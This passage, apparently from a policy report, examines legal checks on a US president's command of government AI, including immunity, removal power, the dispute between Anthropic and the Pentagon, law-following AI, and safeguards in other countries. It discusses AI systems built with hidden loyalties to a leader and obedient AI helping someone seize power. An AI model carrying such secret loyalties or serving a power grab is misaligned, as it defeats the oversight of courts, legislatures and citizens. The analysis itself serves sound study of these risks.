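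Automated administration could be better on both counts. Software does not obstruct a policy out of party loyalty, and it can record every step. Forethought itself says that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in text that other AI systems can check. That text may not accurately show how a system reached its decision, but the same is true of an official's memo.

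A recent case shows the limits of records. Early in 2025 OPM gave 20 people from DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team, access to at least 14 of its systems, and for a time the career administrators of its databases lost their access. MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access* reports that a judge found in October 2026 that giving DOGE this access was unlawful. OPM used access logs to check whether anyone had taken the plaintiffs' data and found no evidence of it, but it ran the check itself, more than a year after granting the access.

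The democratic objection would apply more strongly to an AI system that refused unlawful orders, because officials hold their posts under laws that Congress passed, while engineers at a private company might write the system's rules. Legislators could write and publish the rules themselves so that voters would know in advance what the system would refuse, but plotters would also learn which orders to disguise.

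## Legal limits on a US president's command of AI

A president who gave a government AI system an unlawful order would be unlikely to go to prison for it. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), which arose from charges that Donald Trump tried to overturn his defeat in the 2020 election, the Supreme Court held that presidents have broad immunity from prosecution for official acts.

### Three levels of immunity

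Presidents have absolute immunity when they use core powers, which the Constitution gives to the president alone. Congress can't make it a crime to use these powers, and courts can't examine how a president used them. The Supreme Court's examples include granting pardons, recognising foreign governments, dismissing senior officials and deciding which crimes to investigate. The Court also listed commanding the armed forces among a president's duties, but it did not say how much of that command belongs to the president alone. The Constitution also gives Congress power to make rules for the armed forces, so it is unclear whether absolute immunity would cover an order to a military AI system.

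Other official acts have at least presumptive immunity. Prosecutors can overcome it only by showing that a criminal charge would not threaten the executive branch's authority or interfere with its work. This immunity covers any act that is not "manifestly or palpably" beyond the president's authority.

A president has no immunity for unofficial acts. But judges deciding whether an act was official may not consider the president's motives, or call the act unofficial merely because it broke a law that applies to everyone.

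Under these rules, Trump had absolute immunity for pressing the Justice Department to investigate election fraud, even if the investigations were shams, as prosecutors alleged. He had presumptive immunity for pressing Vice-President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes. The Court left it to the trial judge to decide whether organising false slates of electors was an official act, but prosecutors dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election.

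The ruling also bars prosecutors, even in a trial about unofficial acts, from using testimony or private records from the president or his advisers to probe acts that are immune. In a bribery case, for example, they could use the public record to show that the president granted a favour and could prove what he took in return, but they could not use his private papers to show why he granted it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined most of the opinion but not this part, because she thought it would cripple such prosecutions.

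This rule could reduce the value of AI logs. A complete record of a president's instructions to an AI system might be the best evidence of an unlawful order, but a court might treat it as a private record of an official act and keep it from a jury. Congress could still use it in an impeachment.

The majority in *Trump v. United States* argued mainly that fear of prison would make presidents too cautious to do their jobs. Sotomayor (2024) replied in dissent that the Constitution's text gives presidents no immunity from criminal prosecution. She warned that the ruling would protect a president who ordered navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, dismissed this as an extreme hypothetical but did not explain why the order would fall outside the immunity.

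### Impeachment, injunctions and pardons

Congress can impeach and remove a president even for acts that are immune from prosecution, but conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate. After the 2026 midterms, Democrats would need about a dozen Republican votes to convict.

Judges can also block a president's policy by giving orders to his subordinates. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, who was running them. Courts rarely give orders to a president directly, and they have seldom needed to, because presidents have always had to act through officials like Sawyer.

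Those subordinates can go to prison for carrying out a criminal order, since the immunity belongs only to the president. The pardon power weakens this threat, because a president can pardon any federal crime already committed, even before prosecutors bring charges. He can't pardon a crime in advance, so an official who breaks the law for him must trust him to grant a pardon later. Trump made that trust easier in January 2025, when he granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the attack on the Capitol.

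A president can pardon many people at once. After the Civil War, as the Supreme Court noted in the immunity case, President Johnson offered a full pardon to former rebels who would swear allegiance to the Union. But when a plan needs thousands of people, some of them will doubt the president's promise of a pardon. A president with obedient AI systems might need to convince only the few people who control those systems.

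Federal pardons don't cover state crimes, so a state could prosecute a federal engineer who helped rig its vote count. However, federal officials have a defence if they reasonably did what their federal duties required.

### The president's control over other officials

Unitary executive theory is the view that the US Constitution gives the president control over everyone who exercises executive power. Its supporters cite the Constitution's text, which vests "the executive Power" in "a President". They also argue that presidential control makes government accountable, because voters can't remove a regulator but can remove the president who supervises her. James Madison described a "chain of dependence" from the lowest officers to the president and from him to the community.

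Critics reply that the Constitution does not mention a power to dismiss officials and that its drafters did not debate one at the Constitutional Convention. Since 1887, Congress has also created agencies with some independence, and it may have given them so much power only because presidents could not control them.

The first major Supreme Court case on the president's power to remove officials was *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Wilson had dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which a statute required. The Court held that the president could remove executive officers and that Congress could not require him to get the Senate's consent first.

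Nine years later, *Humphrey's Executor* created a large exception. President Roosevelt had dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition and protects consumers, although the law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court unanimously ruled the dismissal unlawful. It considered the FTC's work mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", so the commissioners did not have to answer to the president.

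Later rulings narrowed the exception. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court upheld job protection for a special prosecutor but remarked that the FTC's powers would by then be considered at least partly executive. Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, argued for full presidential control. By 2020 a majority had largely adopted his view, and in *Seila Law* it held that the president could dismiss the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will.

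The Supreme Court ended the exception in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on 29 June. In March 2025 Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts reasoned that the FTC does executive work because it makes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. He also argued that if Congress could protect the FTC's commissioners from dismissal, it could protect the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling gave presidents "a power unknown even to the English Crown" (quoted in Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

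On the same day, the Court allowed Lisa Cook to remain a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. According to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026), the ruling was narrow and held that the administration had not let her argue her case before dismissing her.

A person can support presidential control over officials without believing that a president may break the law. According to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026), Saikrishna Prakash, a leading advocate of unitary executive theory since the 1990s, has more recently warned of a culture of presidential lawlessness.

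### An independent regulator for AI

After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't create a regulator of AI companies that is independent of the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties. A commission would exercise that power if it licensed advanced AI systems or fined companies for hidden loyalties in their systems. A president could therefore dismiss commissioners who were investigating a company that had promised him obedient systems, or who refused to harass a company that wouldn't make that promise.

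Congress could still restrict how such a commission makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. These rules would need careful wording, because a president might dismiss the two minority members of a five-seat commission. If decisions required four votes, the remaining three members could not act, so the president could block the commission but not take it over. If decisions required four-fifths of the members in office, those three could do as he wished.

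An inspection body that belonged to Congress would be safer from dismissal by the president. It could examine the government's AI systems and publish its findings, but it couldn't order anyone to switch them off, because the Constitution doesn't let officials who answer to Congress execute the law.

### From legal control to real control

A president's right to dismiss officials has never given him control over everything they do. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that the real limits on presidential power have always been practical, because one person can't supervise 400 agencies and nearly three million employees. Even an unusually diligent president can follow perhaps 30 major issues and has to leave the rest to others.

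Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this limit. A model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could predict what he would want on questions he had never considered, such as a wetlands permit or a rule on organic labels. Agencies could run every memo and recommendation through it, and aides could check a sample of its answers with the president to keep it accurate. Software could also scan officials' messages for signs of disloyalty. In early 2025, according to Rozenshtein, Trump's cost-cutting team used an open model from Meta to sort employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation.

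He describes four other ways AI could increase presidential power. Constant AI-assisted attacks could justify a permanent state of emergency. Automated surveillance could let the government punish every violation of laws that Congress wrote expecting officials to overlook minor violations. A president could flood the public with personalised messages, because the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. Secret military systems could act before anyone could review them, and even the officials in charge might not understand why. He thinks none of this requires AI as capable as people, and that most of it fits within existing constitutional doctrine.

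Rozenshtein's argument is strongest on monitoring, which needs only software that can read and sort text. It is weaker on modelling the president's mind, because presidents change their views and contradict themselves, and nobody has shown that a model could reliably predict their decisions across the whole government. If agencies obeyed such a model, much of the power would belong to the aides or contractors who chose its training data and settings. DiNapoli (2026), in a reply to Rozenshtein, warns that a model centred on the Oval Office could also change how the government makes and records decisions.

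Still, *Slaughter* makes the combination of AI and the power to dismiss officials more dangerous than it was when Rozenshtein gave his lecture in October 2025. A president who doesn't know which of his officials are resisting him can't target dismissals well, but software could identify them.

### Who can change the rules on AI

By April 2026 the federal inventory of AI uses had grown to 3,611 entries, 1,818 of them in operation or being trialed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The table ranks the rules that govern such systems from hardest to easiest for a president to change alone.

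| Rule | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statutes | Require reports on autonomous weapons and bind officials who use AI as they bind everyone else | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers without him |
| Supplier contracts | Can forbid particular uses | Both parties, but the government can usually cancel |
| Defense Department directive on autonomous weapons | Requires human judgement over force and senior review of some weapons | The Pentagon, which must tell Congress |
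| White House guidance to agencies | Sets safeguards for "high-impact" civilian AI | The president's budget office |
| September 2026 accord | Commits AI companies to internal controls and outside audits | Any signatory can ignore it |

Few statutes deal specifically with what the executive may do with AI. In the defence bill for 2025, Congress declared that humans should remain involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this was a statement of policy with no penalty attached. General laws are more useful because they also cover actions carried out with AI. For example, a law against spying on citizens without a warrant applies whether an official or a machine monitors the call, although it can be enforced only if someone discovers the violation.

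A Defense Department directive, last revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A president could weaken the directive quickly but not secretly, because Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change within 30 days.

The White House guidance is easier to change. In April 2025 the budget office told agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove obstacles to it. It also issued safeguards that month, which it could withdraw without approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

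On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Audits might help reveal whether a company had built a secret loyalty into its systems. But the commitments cover only how companies run themselves, so they do not limit what a president may tell a government system to do.

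### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Supplier contracts rank second in the table because a president can't rewrite them alone, but a dispute in 2026 showed how easily he can bypass them.

The AI company Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department but would not let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to lift the restrictions, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security. The department labelled it a "supply chain risk", a designation normally meant for suppliers that might sabotage a system or let an enemy into it. The department began removing Claude from its work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within days.

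Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. That summer, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and may bar its contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal agencies may still use it under this ruling. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

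Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the designation depended on what the company did. Anthropic had admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block tasks that the department thought the contract allowed.

A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and that a company that can switch off a military system to prevent an abuse can also do so for its own purposes. A supplier's power to refuse an illegal order is close to the power that makes secret loyalties dangerous.

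But the reasoning weakens the hope that suppliers will restrain a president. If a company builds a refusal into its model, the government may now treat the refusal as a security risk. The designation also hurts the company's business with other defence contractors, which gives its competitors a reason to promise fewer restrictions. This case was about lawful uses that a company disliked. A company that refused a plainly illegal order would have a much stronger defence in court, but the government could change suppliers before any judge ruled.

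### One unlawful order in the courts

Suppose a president tells an AI system that manages the government's no-fly list to add everyone who has organised a peaceful protest against him. The system finds 40,000 people overnight, and airlines receive the new list the next morning. The order is clearly illegal, because punishing people for peaceful protest violates the First Amendment.

The victims would first have to find out why they couldn't fly. Each would be stopped at an airport without an explanation, and might assume that the system had confused her with someone else. People would see the pattern only if protesters compared their experiences, a reporter investigated, or someone with access to the system leaked the instruction. When officials compile such a list by hand, dozens of them might notice what the names have in common.

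To sue, a person must show that the government has harmed her or is about to. Someone who had missed a flight because of the system could show this easily, but someone who only suspected that it was watching her probably could not. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who feared that the government was intercepting their calls, because they could not show that it was doing so or soon would. If the president had used the same system only to follow the protesters, perhaps no one could sue.

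Once someone sued, a judge could issue a temporary restraining order within hours, which normally lasts up to two weeks. But the judge would want evidence, and the government might claim that the reasons for the listings were state secrets. One lawsuit over the no-fly list, filed by a group of Americans in 2010, took four years to produce a ruling that the government's process for challenging a listing was unconstitutional. Even a ruling on the third day would come too late to stop a system that finished its work overnight.

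The judge's order might then protect very few people. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone in the country. An injunction may go no further than giving complete relief to the people who sued. If only one protester sued, she could fly again, but the other 39,999 might still be on the list.

Class actions offer a way around this limit, because one person can sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Less than two weeks after *CASA*, a New Hampshire judge used a class action to block the policy at issue in that case, the denial of citizenship to some babies born in the United States. Automation may make class actions easier, because a class needs a common complaint. That is hard to show when hundreds of officials made separate decisions, but here a single instruction put all 40,000 people on the list.

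The government might try to end the case by quietly removing the first protester's name, much as Australia cancelled debts to avoid a ruling on Robodebt. *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) would make that difficult. The government had taken a man off the no-fly list, but the Supreme Court unanimously let him continue his suit because the government had not shown that it would never put him back for the same reasons.

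If the protesters won, the judge would order the officials who run the system to restore the old list, because an injunction can't bind software. Injunctions can also bind people who knowingly help the defendants disobey, which might include the supplier's engineers. Airlines could also let the protesters board once a court had declared the new list illegal.

If the officials refused, the judge could fine them or jail them for contempt. She would depend on the US Marshals to make the arrests, and they work for the Justice Department. A president can pardon criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience, but probably not civil contempt, whose penalties last only until the person obeys. Daily fines on a contractor might be the judge's most effective penalty, because a company with bank accounts and other customers has more to lose than an official who has been promised a pardon.

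Appeals would add to the delay. Slaughter won in two lower courts, but the Supreme Court suspended her reinstatement while it considered the case. It ruled against her 15 months after her dismissal. If the Court also suspended a ruling against the no-fly list, the protesters could be unable to fly for an entire election campaign.

### AI that follows the law

Courts review orders after they are given, so some lawyers want AI systems to refuse unlawful ones immediately. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, argues that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only as far as the law allows. The agents would have to obey a broad set of legal rules, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Earlier proposals required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary,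 because modern AI can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language. They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents, as the law already does with companies.

O'Keefe returned to the subject with Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026). They expect AI to reach the federal workforce in this administration or a later one, and they set out a research agenda for protecting the rule of law when it does.

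A basic difficulty is deciding whose reading of the law the system should follow. In February 2025 Trump ordered executive branch employees to treat his and the attorney general's legal opinions as controlling. An AI system given the same order would follow the law only as the president interpreted it, so it would add the protesters to the no-fly list if his lawyers had approved the plan. A system that relied on its own reading could make mistakes across the whole government at once, and officials would have no obvious way to correct it.

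As a compromise, the system could treat court rulings as final, consult the government's lawyers on ordinary questions, and refuse a short list of acts regardless of their advice. The list might include punishing people for their political views, interfering with a vote count and ignoring an injunction. These rules would not cover every abuse, but would cover many of the orders someone would need to give to seize power. If the system were connected directly to the courts, a judge's order could also stop it without an official's help.

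A president might argue that such a system was unconstitutional. He could say that if he may dismiss any official who won't carry out his policies, Congress can't force him to use a machine that refuses to carry them out. His case would be strongest for military systems, because he is commander-in-chief.

Congress has good arguments that it can regulate the executive's use of AI. It controls federal spending and can make rules for the armed forces, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for agencies. A president also has no constitutional right to break a valid law, so an AI system that refused only illegal orders would take little authority from him. Rozenshtein wants courts to hold that Article II, which sets out presidential power, does not stop Congress from regulating the executive's AI. No court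 has yet decided the question, and *Slaughter* concerned officials rather than software.

A statute requiring law-following AI would solve much of the problem Anthropic faced, because the government could hardly call a supplier a security risk for building in a restriction that the law required. The statute would also answer the objection that private engineers had made the rules. But O'Keefe's proposal still depends on someone checking that the deployed system is the one Congress required, and the president's own staff would control the system once it was running.

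### What the new Congress can do without a signature

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but if Trump vetoes a bill on government AI, they will need Republican votes to override him. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require about 40 Republicans in the House and a dozen in the Senate. Congress has overridden Trump once, on 1 January 2021, after he vetoed the annual defence bill in 2020.

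Congress needs only a majority to investigate. Committees can demand contracts, test results and logs, question officials and company executives under oath, and ask Congress's auditors to examine particular systems. Companies usually comply, but officials may refuse, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute anyone who defies a subpoena. The House can sue instead, but its attempt to question Donald McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel, took about two years. Each chamber can also have people arrested for contempt, although neither has done so since the 1930s.

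The House and Senate can refuse to pay for an AI system. A president can veto a spending bill but can't make Congress pass one, so either chamber can insist that the next defence budget include limits on military AI. This is probably the new majority's strongest power, but a long budget dispute would hurt soldiers and other federal staff, and voters might blame Congress. Some programmes could also continue without new money, because a law passed in 2025 gave the Pentagon about $150 billion that it can spend until 2029.

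The Senate can reject nominees, and it could ask every candidate for a senior defence post to promise publicly not to deploy AI that is loyal to the president personally. But it can't stop a president from using acting officials for months at a time. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Senate could also prevent a commission from acting by leaving it with too few members for a quorum. That would help against a captured regulator but would also leave AI companies with less supervision.

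Members of Congress can make public what they learn. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record. A member who learned that the no-fly system had received an illegal instruction could disclose it in the same way. That would give the protesters the evidence they needed to sue, and officials who still had a choice would know what they were being asked to do.

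## Institutions in other countries that matter for AI

### South Korea: a decree, a vote and a trial

South Korea's martial law crisis of December 2024 is the best recent test of institutions in a country that matters for AI. President Yoon declared martial law at about 10.30 p.m. on 3 December. Half an hour later, his military commander banned all political activity, took control of the media and allowed arrests without warrants. The constitution permits martial law in wartime or a comparable emergency, but the president must lift it if a majority of all members of the National Assembly ask him to. To keep martial law in force, Yoon therefore had to prevent 151 of the 300 lawmakers from gathering to vote against it.

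Police closed the Assembly's gates, and some lawmakers, including the 67-year-old speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed the fence. Special forces landed shortly before midnight. At about 1 a.m. the 190 lawmakers who had reached the chamber, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to end it about three and a half hours later.

The lawmakers won this race partly because people on the other side were slow. The table lists the steps that depended on someone declining to act. Most of the details come from testimony by officers and officials, some of whom faced charges and had reason to stress their reluctance. Yoon denies telling anyone to drag lawmakers out.

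| What the plan needed | Who held back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance for helicopters to cross restricted airspace | An operations officer, because nobody told him their purpose | Troops landed about 40 minutes late |
| Special forces to remove lawmakers from the chamber | Their commander, Kwak Jong-keun, and officers at the scene | The vote went ahead |
| More troops at the Assembly | Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who told them not to cross the Han River | They never arrived |
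| Help from the intelligence service in finding politicians to arrest | Hong Jang-won, its deputy director | Soldiers arrested none of them |
| Officers to take the election commission's servers | Military lawyers, who objected, and the officers, who waited outside | The servers stayed where they were |
| Bodyguards to shield Yoon from arrest in January 2025 | Most of the guards, at the second attempt | Investigators arrested him |

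The helicopters landed about 75 minutes before the vote, so a delay of 40 minutes may have been decisive. Hardly anyone mutinied, but soldiers who went where their commanders sent them then asked questions, waited or moved slowly. The Constitutional Court later said the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties passively.

Removing Yoon also required votes from his own party. Most of its lawmakers boycotted the first impeachment vote, on 7 December, and it failed. A week later, 204 lawmakers voted to impeach, four more than the two-thirds majority required, including at least 12 from his party.

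The case then went to a Constitutional Court that had only six of its nine judges. Removal takes six votes, so one dissenting judge could have kept Yoon in office. The acting president, Han Duck-soo, refused to appoint the three judges the Assembly had chosen. The Assembly impeached Han as well, and his replacement appointed two of the three. KBS World's *‘Grave Breach of Constitutional Order’* reports that all eight judges voted to remove Yoon on 4 April 2025 and accepted all five of the Assembly's grounds.

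Yoon's criminal trials have gone on much longer. The judges who sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection found an intent to subvert the constitution and ruled that sending soldiers and police against the Assembly was a "riot", according to JURIST's *Former South Korea president sentenced to life in prison* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) reports that they concluded he had wanted to arrest his opponents and hold unchecked power indefinitely. Yoon's defence minister had given military counterintelligence a list of 14 politicians to arrest, including Woo and Lee Jae Myung, who is now president. *S. Korean court sentences ex-Pres. to 7 years* (Kim, 2026) reports that Yoon's separate seven-year sentence also covers his resistance to arrest.

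Courts have also punished people who went along with him. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reports that appeal judges shortened the former justice minister's 25-year sentence in October but upheld his conviction for taking part in the insurrection. They reasoned that, given his career, he must have known the decree was unconstitutional. Han, who was prime minister that night, received 15 years. These punishments give South Korean ministers good reason to refuse a doubtful order, whereas American soldiers rarely face punishment for obeying one.

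In the latest ruling, on 4 December 2026, appeal judges cut Yoon's sentence for sending drones into Pyongyang in October 2024 from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The drones were allegedly meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026) reports that the court is due to rule on his life sentence on 26 January 2027. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, while Yoon argues that declaring martial law was not in itself an insurrection.

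The drone operation went ahead as ordered, but the far larger operation in Seoul failed. The drone flights required a small military unit working in secret, while closing the National Assembly required well over a thousand soldiers working in front of television cameras. This is only one comparison, but it fits the view that plans are harder to stop when fewer people are needed to carry them out.

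South Korea's strongest safeguard is the Assembly's power to end martial law by a simple majority, but lawmakers have to reach a place where they can vote. If machines had sealed the chamber before midnight, most lawmakers would have been stuck outside, and there would have been no vote for Yoon to obey. The weakest point is the president's influence over the security services. Yoon's defence minister and his head of military counterintelligence had both attended the same high school as him.

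### How the other countries score

Nord and colleagues give these scores on the Liberal Democracy Index for 2025. The United States, at 0.57, ranks 51st.

| Country | Role in AI | Score | Rank | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, a leading European laboratory | 0.80 | 9 | Stable |
| Germany | Optics and lasers for chip-making machines | 0.78 | 15 | Stable |
| Netherlands | The most advanced chip-making machines | 0.77 | 18 | Stable |
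| South Korea | Memory chips | 0.74 | 22 | Recovering |
| Japan | Chip materials and equipment | 0.73 | 24 | Stable |
| Taiwan | Most of the world's advanced chips | 0.70 | 29 | Stable |
| Britain | Google DeepMind and government testing of AI | 0.69 | 30 | Declining since 2020 |
| Israel | Chip design and military AI | 0.59 | 48 | Ceased to be a liberal democracy in 2023 |
| India | Engineers, data centres and a huge market | 0.26 | 105 | Down 0.31 since 2008 |
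| China | The main rival to American AI companies | 0.04 | 171 | Stable |

Small gaps in the table mean little, because the uncertainty around most of the democracies' scores is about 0.05 either way.

### Britain

A British government can change almost any law, including those that limit its own power, with a majority of one in the House of Commons. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year. In 2023 the Supreme Court found that Rwanda was not a safe place to send asylum seekers, and Parliament responded with an act declaring that it was. A party can gain this power without broad support, as in 2024, when Labour won 63 per cent of the seats with about 34 per cent of the vote. The ease of changing the law is Britain's weakest point, because a prime minister with a loyal party could legalise many of the steps that an American president would have to take illegally.

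In the UK, the strongest safeguard is that prime ministers can lose their party's support at any time. In July 2022, more than fifty ministers and aides resigned within about two days, and Boris Johnson announced his resignation. Courts can also act quickly. When Johnson had Parliament suspended for five weeks in 2019, all eleven Supreme Court judges who heard the case ruled the suspension unlawful two weeks after it began, and members of Parliament returned the next day. The Lords can also veto outright any bill that would extend a parliament beyond five years, so the Commons can't cancel an election alone.

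Parliament must also renew the Armed Forces Act at least every five years. If it refused, commanders would lose their legal power to punish disobedience, but that loss would matter only while armies consist of people who might disobey.

Nord and colleagues list Britain as a declining democracy for the first time this year, largely because of declines in freedom of expression and the media. Britain still scores 0.90 for legal limits on government, so the listing is weak evidence of whether its judges and legislators would resist a prime minister. In a commentary in the same report, V-Dem's principal investigators object that the start and end dates of such episodes of decline are in many respects arbitrary. Their own comparison of 2015 with 2025 does not place Britain among the countries with strong declines.

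### France

Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president take whatever measures an emergency demands, and it is the most dangerous power in any of these democratic constitutions. The president can use it only if the country's institutions, independence, territory or treaty commitments are under serious and immediate threat and the normal working of government has broken down. The president must consult the prime minister, the heads of both chambers of parliament and the Constitutional Council, but doesn't need their agreement.

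Charles de Gaulle is the only French president to have used the emergency powers in Article 16 of the constitution. He invoked them during the Algiers coup of April 1961 and kept them for five months, long after the coup had collapsed. In 1962, France's highest administrative court held that it could not review his decision to invoke them.

Parliament stays in session throughout, and the president can't dissolve the National Assembly. Since 2008, 60 members of either chamber have been able to ask the Constitutional Council after 30 days whether the conditions for using these powers still hold. The Council must examine the question itself after 60 days, but it only issues a public opinion. The president could therefore command automated forces for a month before any such review, which is a long time given that these powers make most orders look lawful.

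France's strongest safeguard in ordinary times is that the government needs the National Assembly's tolerance to stay in office. The Assembly brought down prime ministers in December 2024 and September 2025. Parliament can also remove a president for a serious breach of duty if two-thirds of each chamber, and then two-thirds of both sitting together, vote to do so.

### Germany

Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, was written to prevent another legal path to dictatorship. Article 79 forbids any amendment, even one parliament passes unanimously, that would affect human dignity, the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states.

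Until December 2024, Germany's Constitutional Court had much weaker protection than the constitutional rules it enforces. A simple majority in parliament could have added judges or changed how long they served, as governments did in Hungary and Poland. The main parties then wrote the court's structure into the Basic Law, which now sets the number of judges at 16, their terms at 12 years and their retirement age at 68, and bars second terms. It also lets one chamber of parliament fill a vacancy if the other is deadlocked. The weakest point is probably that the parties did not entrench the rule that judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected, so an ordinary law could still change it. But if they had entrenched it, any party with a third of the seats could have blocked appointments permanently.

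Germany's parliament has unusually tight control of the army. The Bundestag, the lower house, must approve armed missions abroad, and soldiers can complain directly to a commissioner it elects. The government may use troops against armed insurgents at home only if the police cannot cope, and it must stop if either chamber demands it. Soldiers need not obey an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. The second ground for refusal is broader than any that American soldiers can easily rely on. An army of machines would refuse orders on this ground only if its designers built it to do so.

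### Israel

Israel's weakest point is its constitutional structure. It has no single written constitution, and its one-chamber parliament, the Knesset, can by simple majority change most of the Basic Laws that serve as one. Israel also has no states or provinces to resist a central government that controls the Knesset.

In January 2023 Benjamin Netanyahu's government proposed to give politicians control over judicial appointments and let the Knesset override court rulings. Huge weekly protests followed. Netanyahu announced that he was dismissing his defence minister, who had called for a halt, and a general strike began the next day. He paused the plan that evening. In July more than 1,100 air force reservists said they would stop volunteering, but the coalition still passed a law preventing courts from striking down government decisions as unreasonable. People's refusal to work or serve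 delayed the plan by several months and stopped part of it.

Israel's Supreme Court struck down that law in January 2024 by eight votes to seven. Twelve of the fifteen judges also held that they could review Basic Laws in extreme cases, which makes the court the country's strongest formal safeguard. In March 2025 the Knesset passed another law that gives politicians more influence over judicial appointments, starting after the next election. A few new appointments could change the outcome of cases this close.

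If aircraft had been autonomous and office work automated, the government could have ignored many of the pilots and strikers, and the judges would have had much less support against it.

### Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and India

Japan's constitution has not been amended since it came into force in 1947. An amendment requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers and approval in a referendum. The constitution gives the prime minister no general emergency power like that in Article 16 of France's constitution. The weak point is that Japan's institutions have little practice in checking governments. The same party has led almost every government since 1955, and the Supreme Court has struck down only about a dozen laws.

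Taiwan's strongest safeguard is competition between its parties. Voters have changed the president's party three times since 2000, and in 2024 they elected a president from one party and a legislature led by his opponents. That division has also crippled the Constitutional Court. In late 2024 the legislature required at least ten judges to take part in a case, although the court had only eight, and then rejected the president's nominees. In December 2025 five of the eight declared the rule void, while the other three refused to take part. Taiwan also faces the danger of an invasion by China.

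In the Netherlands, proportional elections mean that no party comes close to governing alone. The two largest parties each won 26 of 150 seats in October 2025. A prime minister who wanted AI systems to obey him personally would have to persuade several rival parties. Dutch courts can test an act of parliament against treaties but not against the constitution, which would be a serious weakness if one party ever won a majority.

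V-Dem has classed India as an electoral autocracy since 2017. One sentence in this year's report calls it an electoral democracy, but the tables and the rest of the text do not. Nord and colleagues cite harassment of journalists and attacks on civil society and the opposition, which are India's weakest points. Despite the autocracy label, India's rulers can lose elections. In 2024 Prime Minister Narendra Modi's party fell short of a majority and needed allies to govern. Elections and opposition-run state governments are still obstacles to unchecked power. So is the Supreme Court's 1973 doctrine that parliament may not amend away the constitution's "basic structure", if judges are willing to use it.

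### China: what used to restrain its leaders

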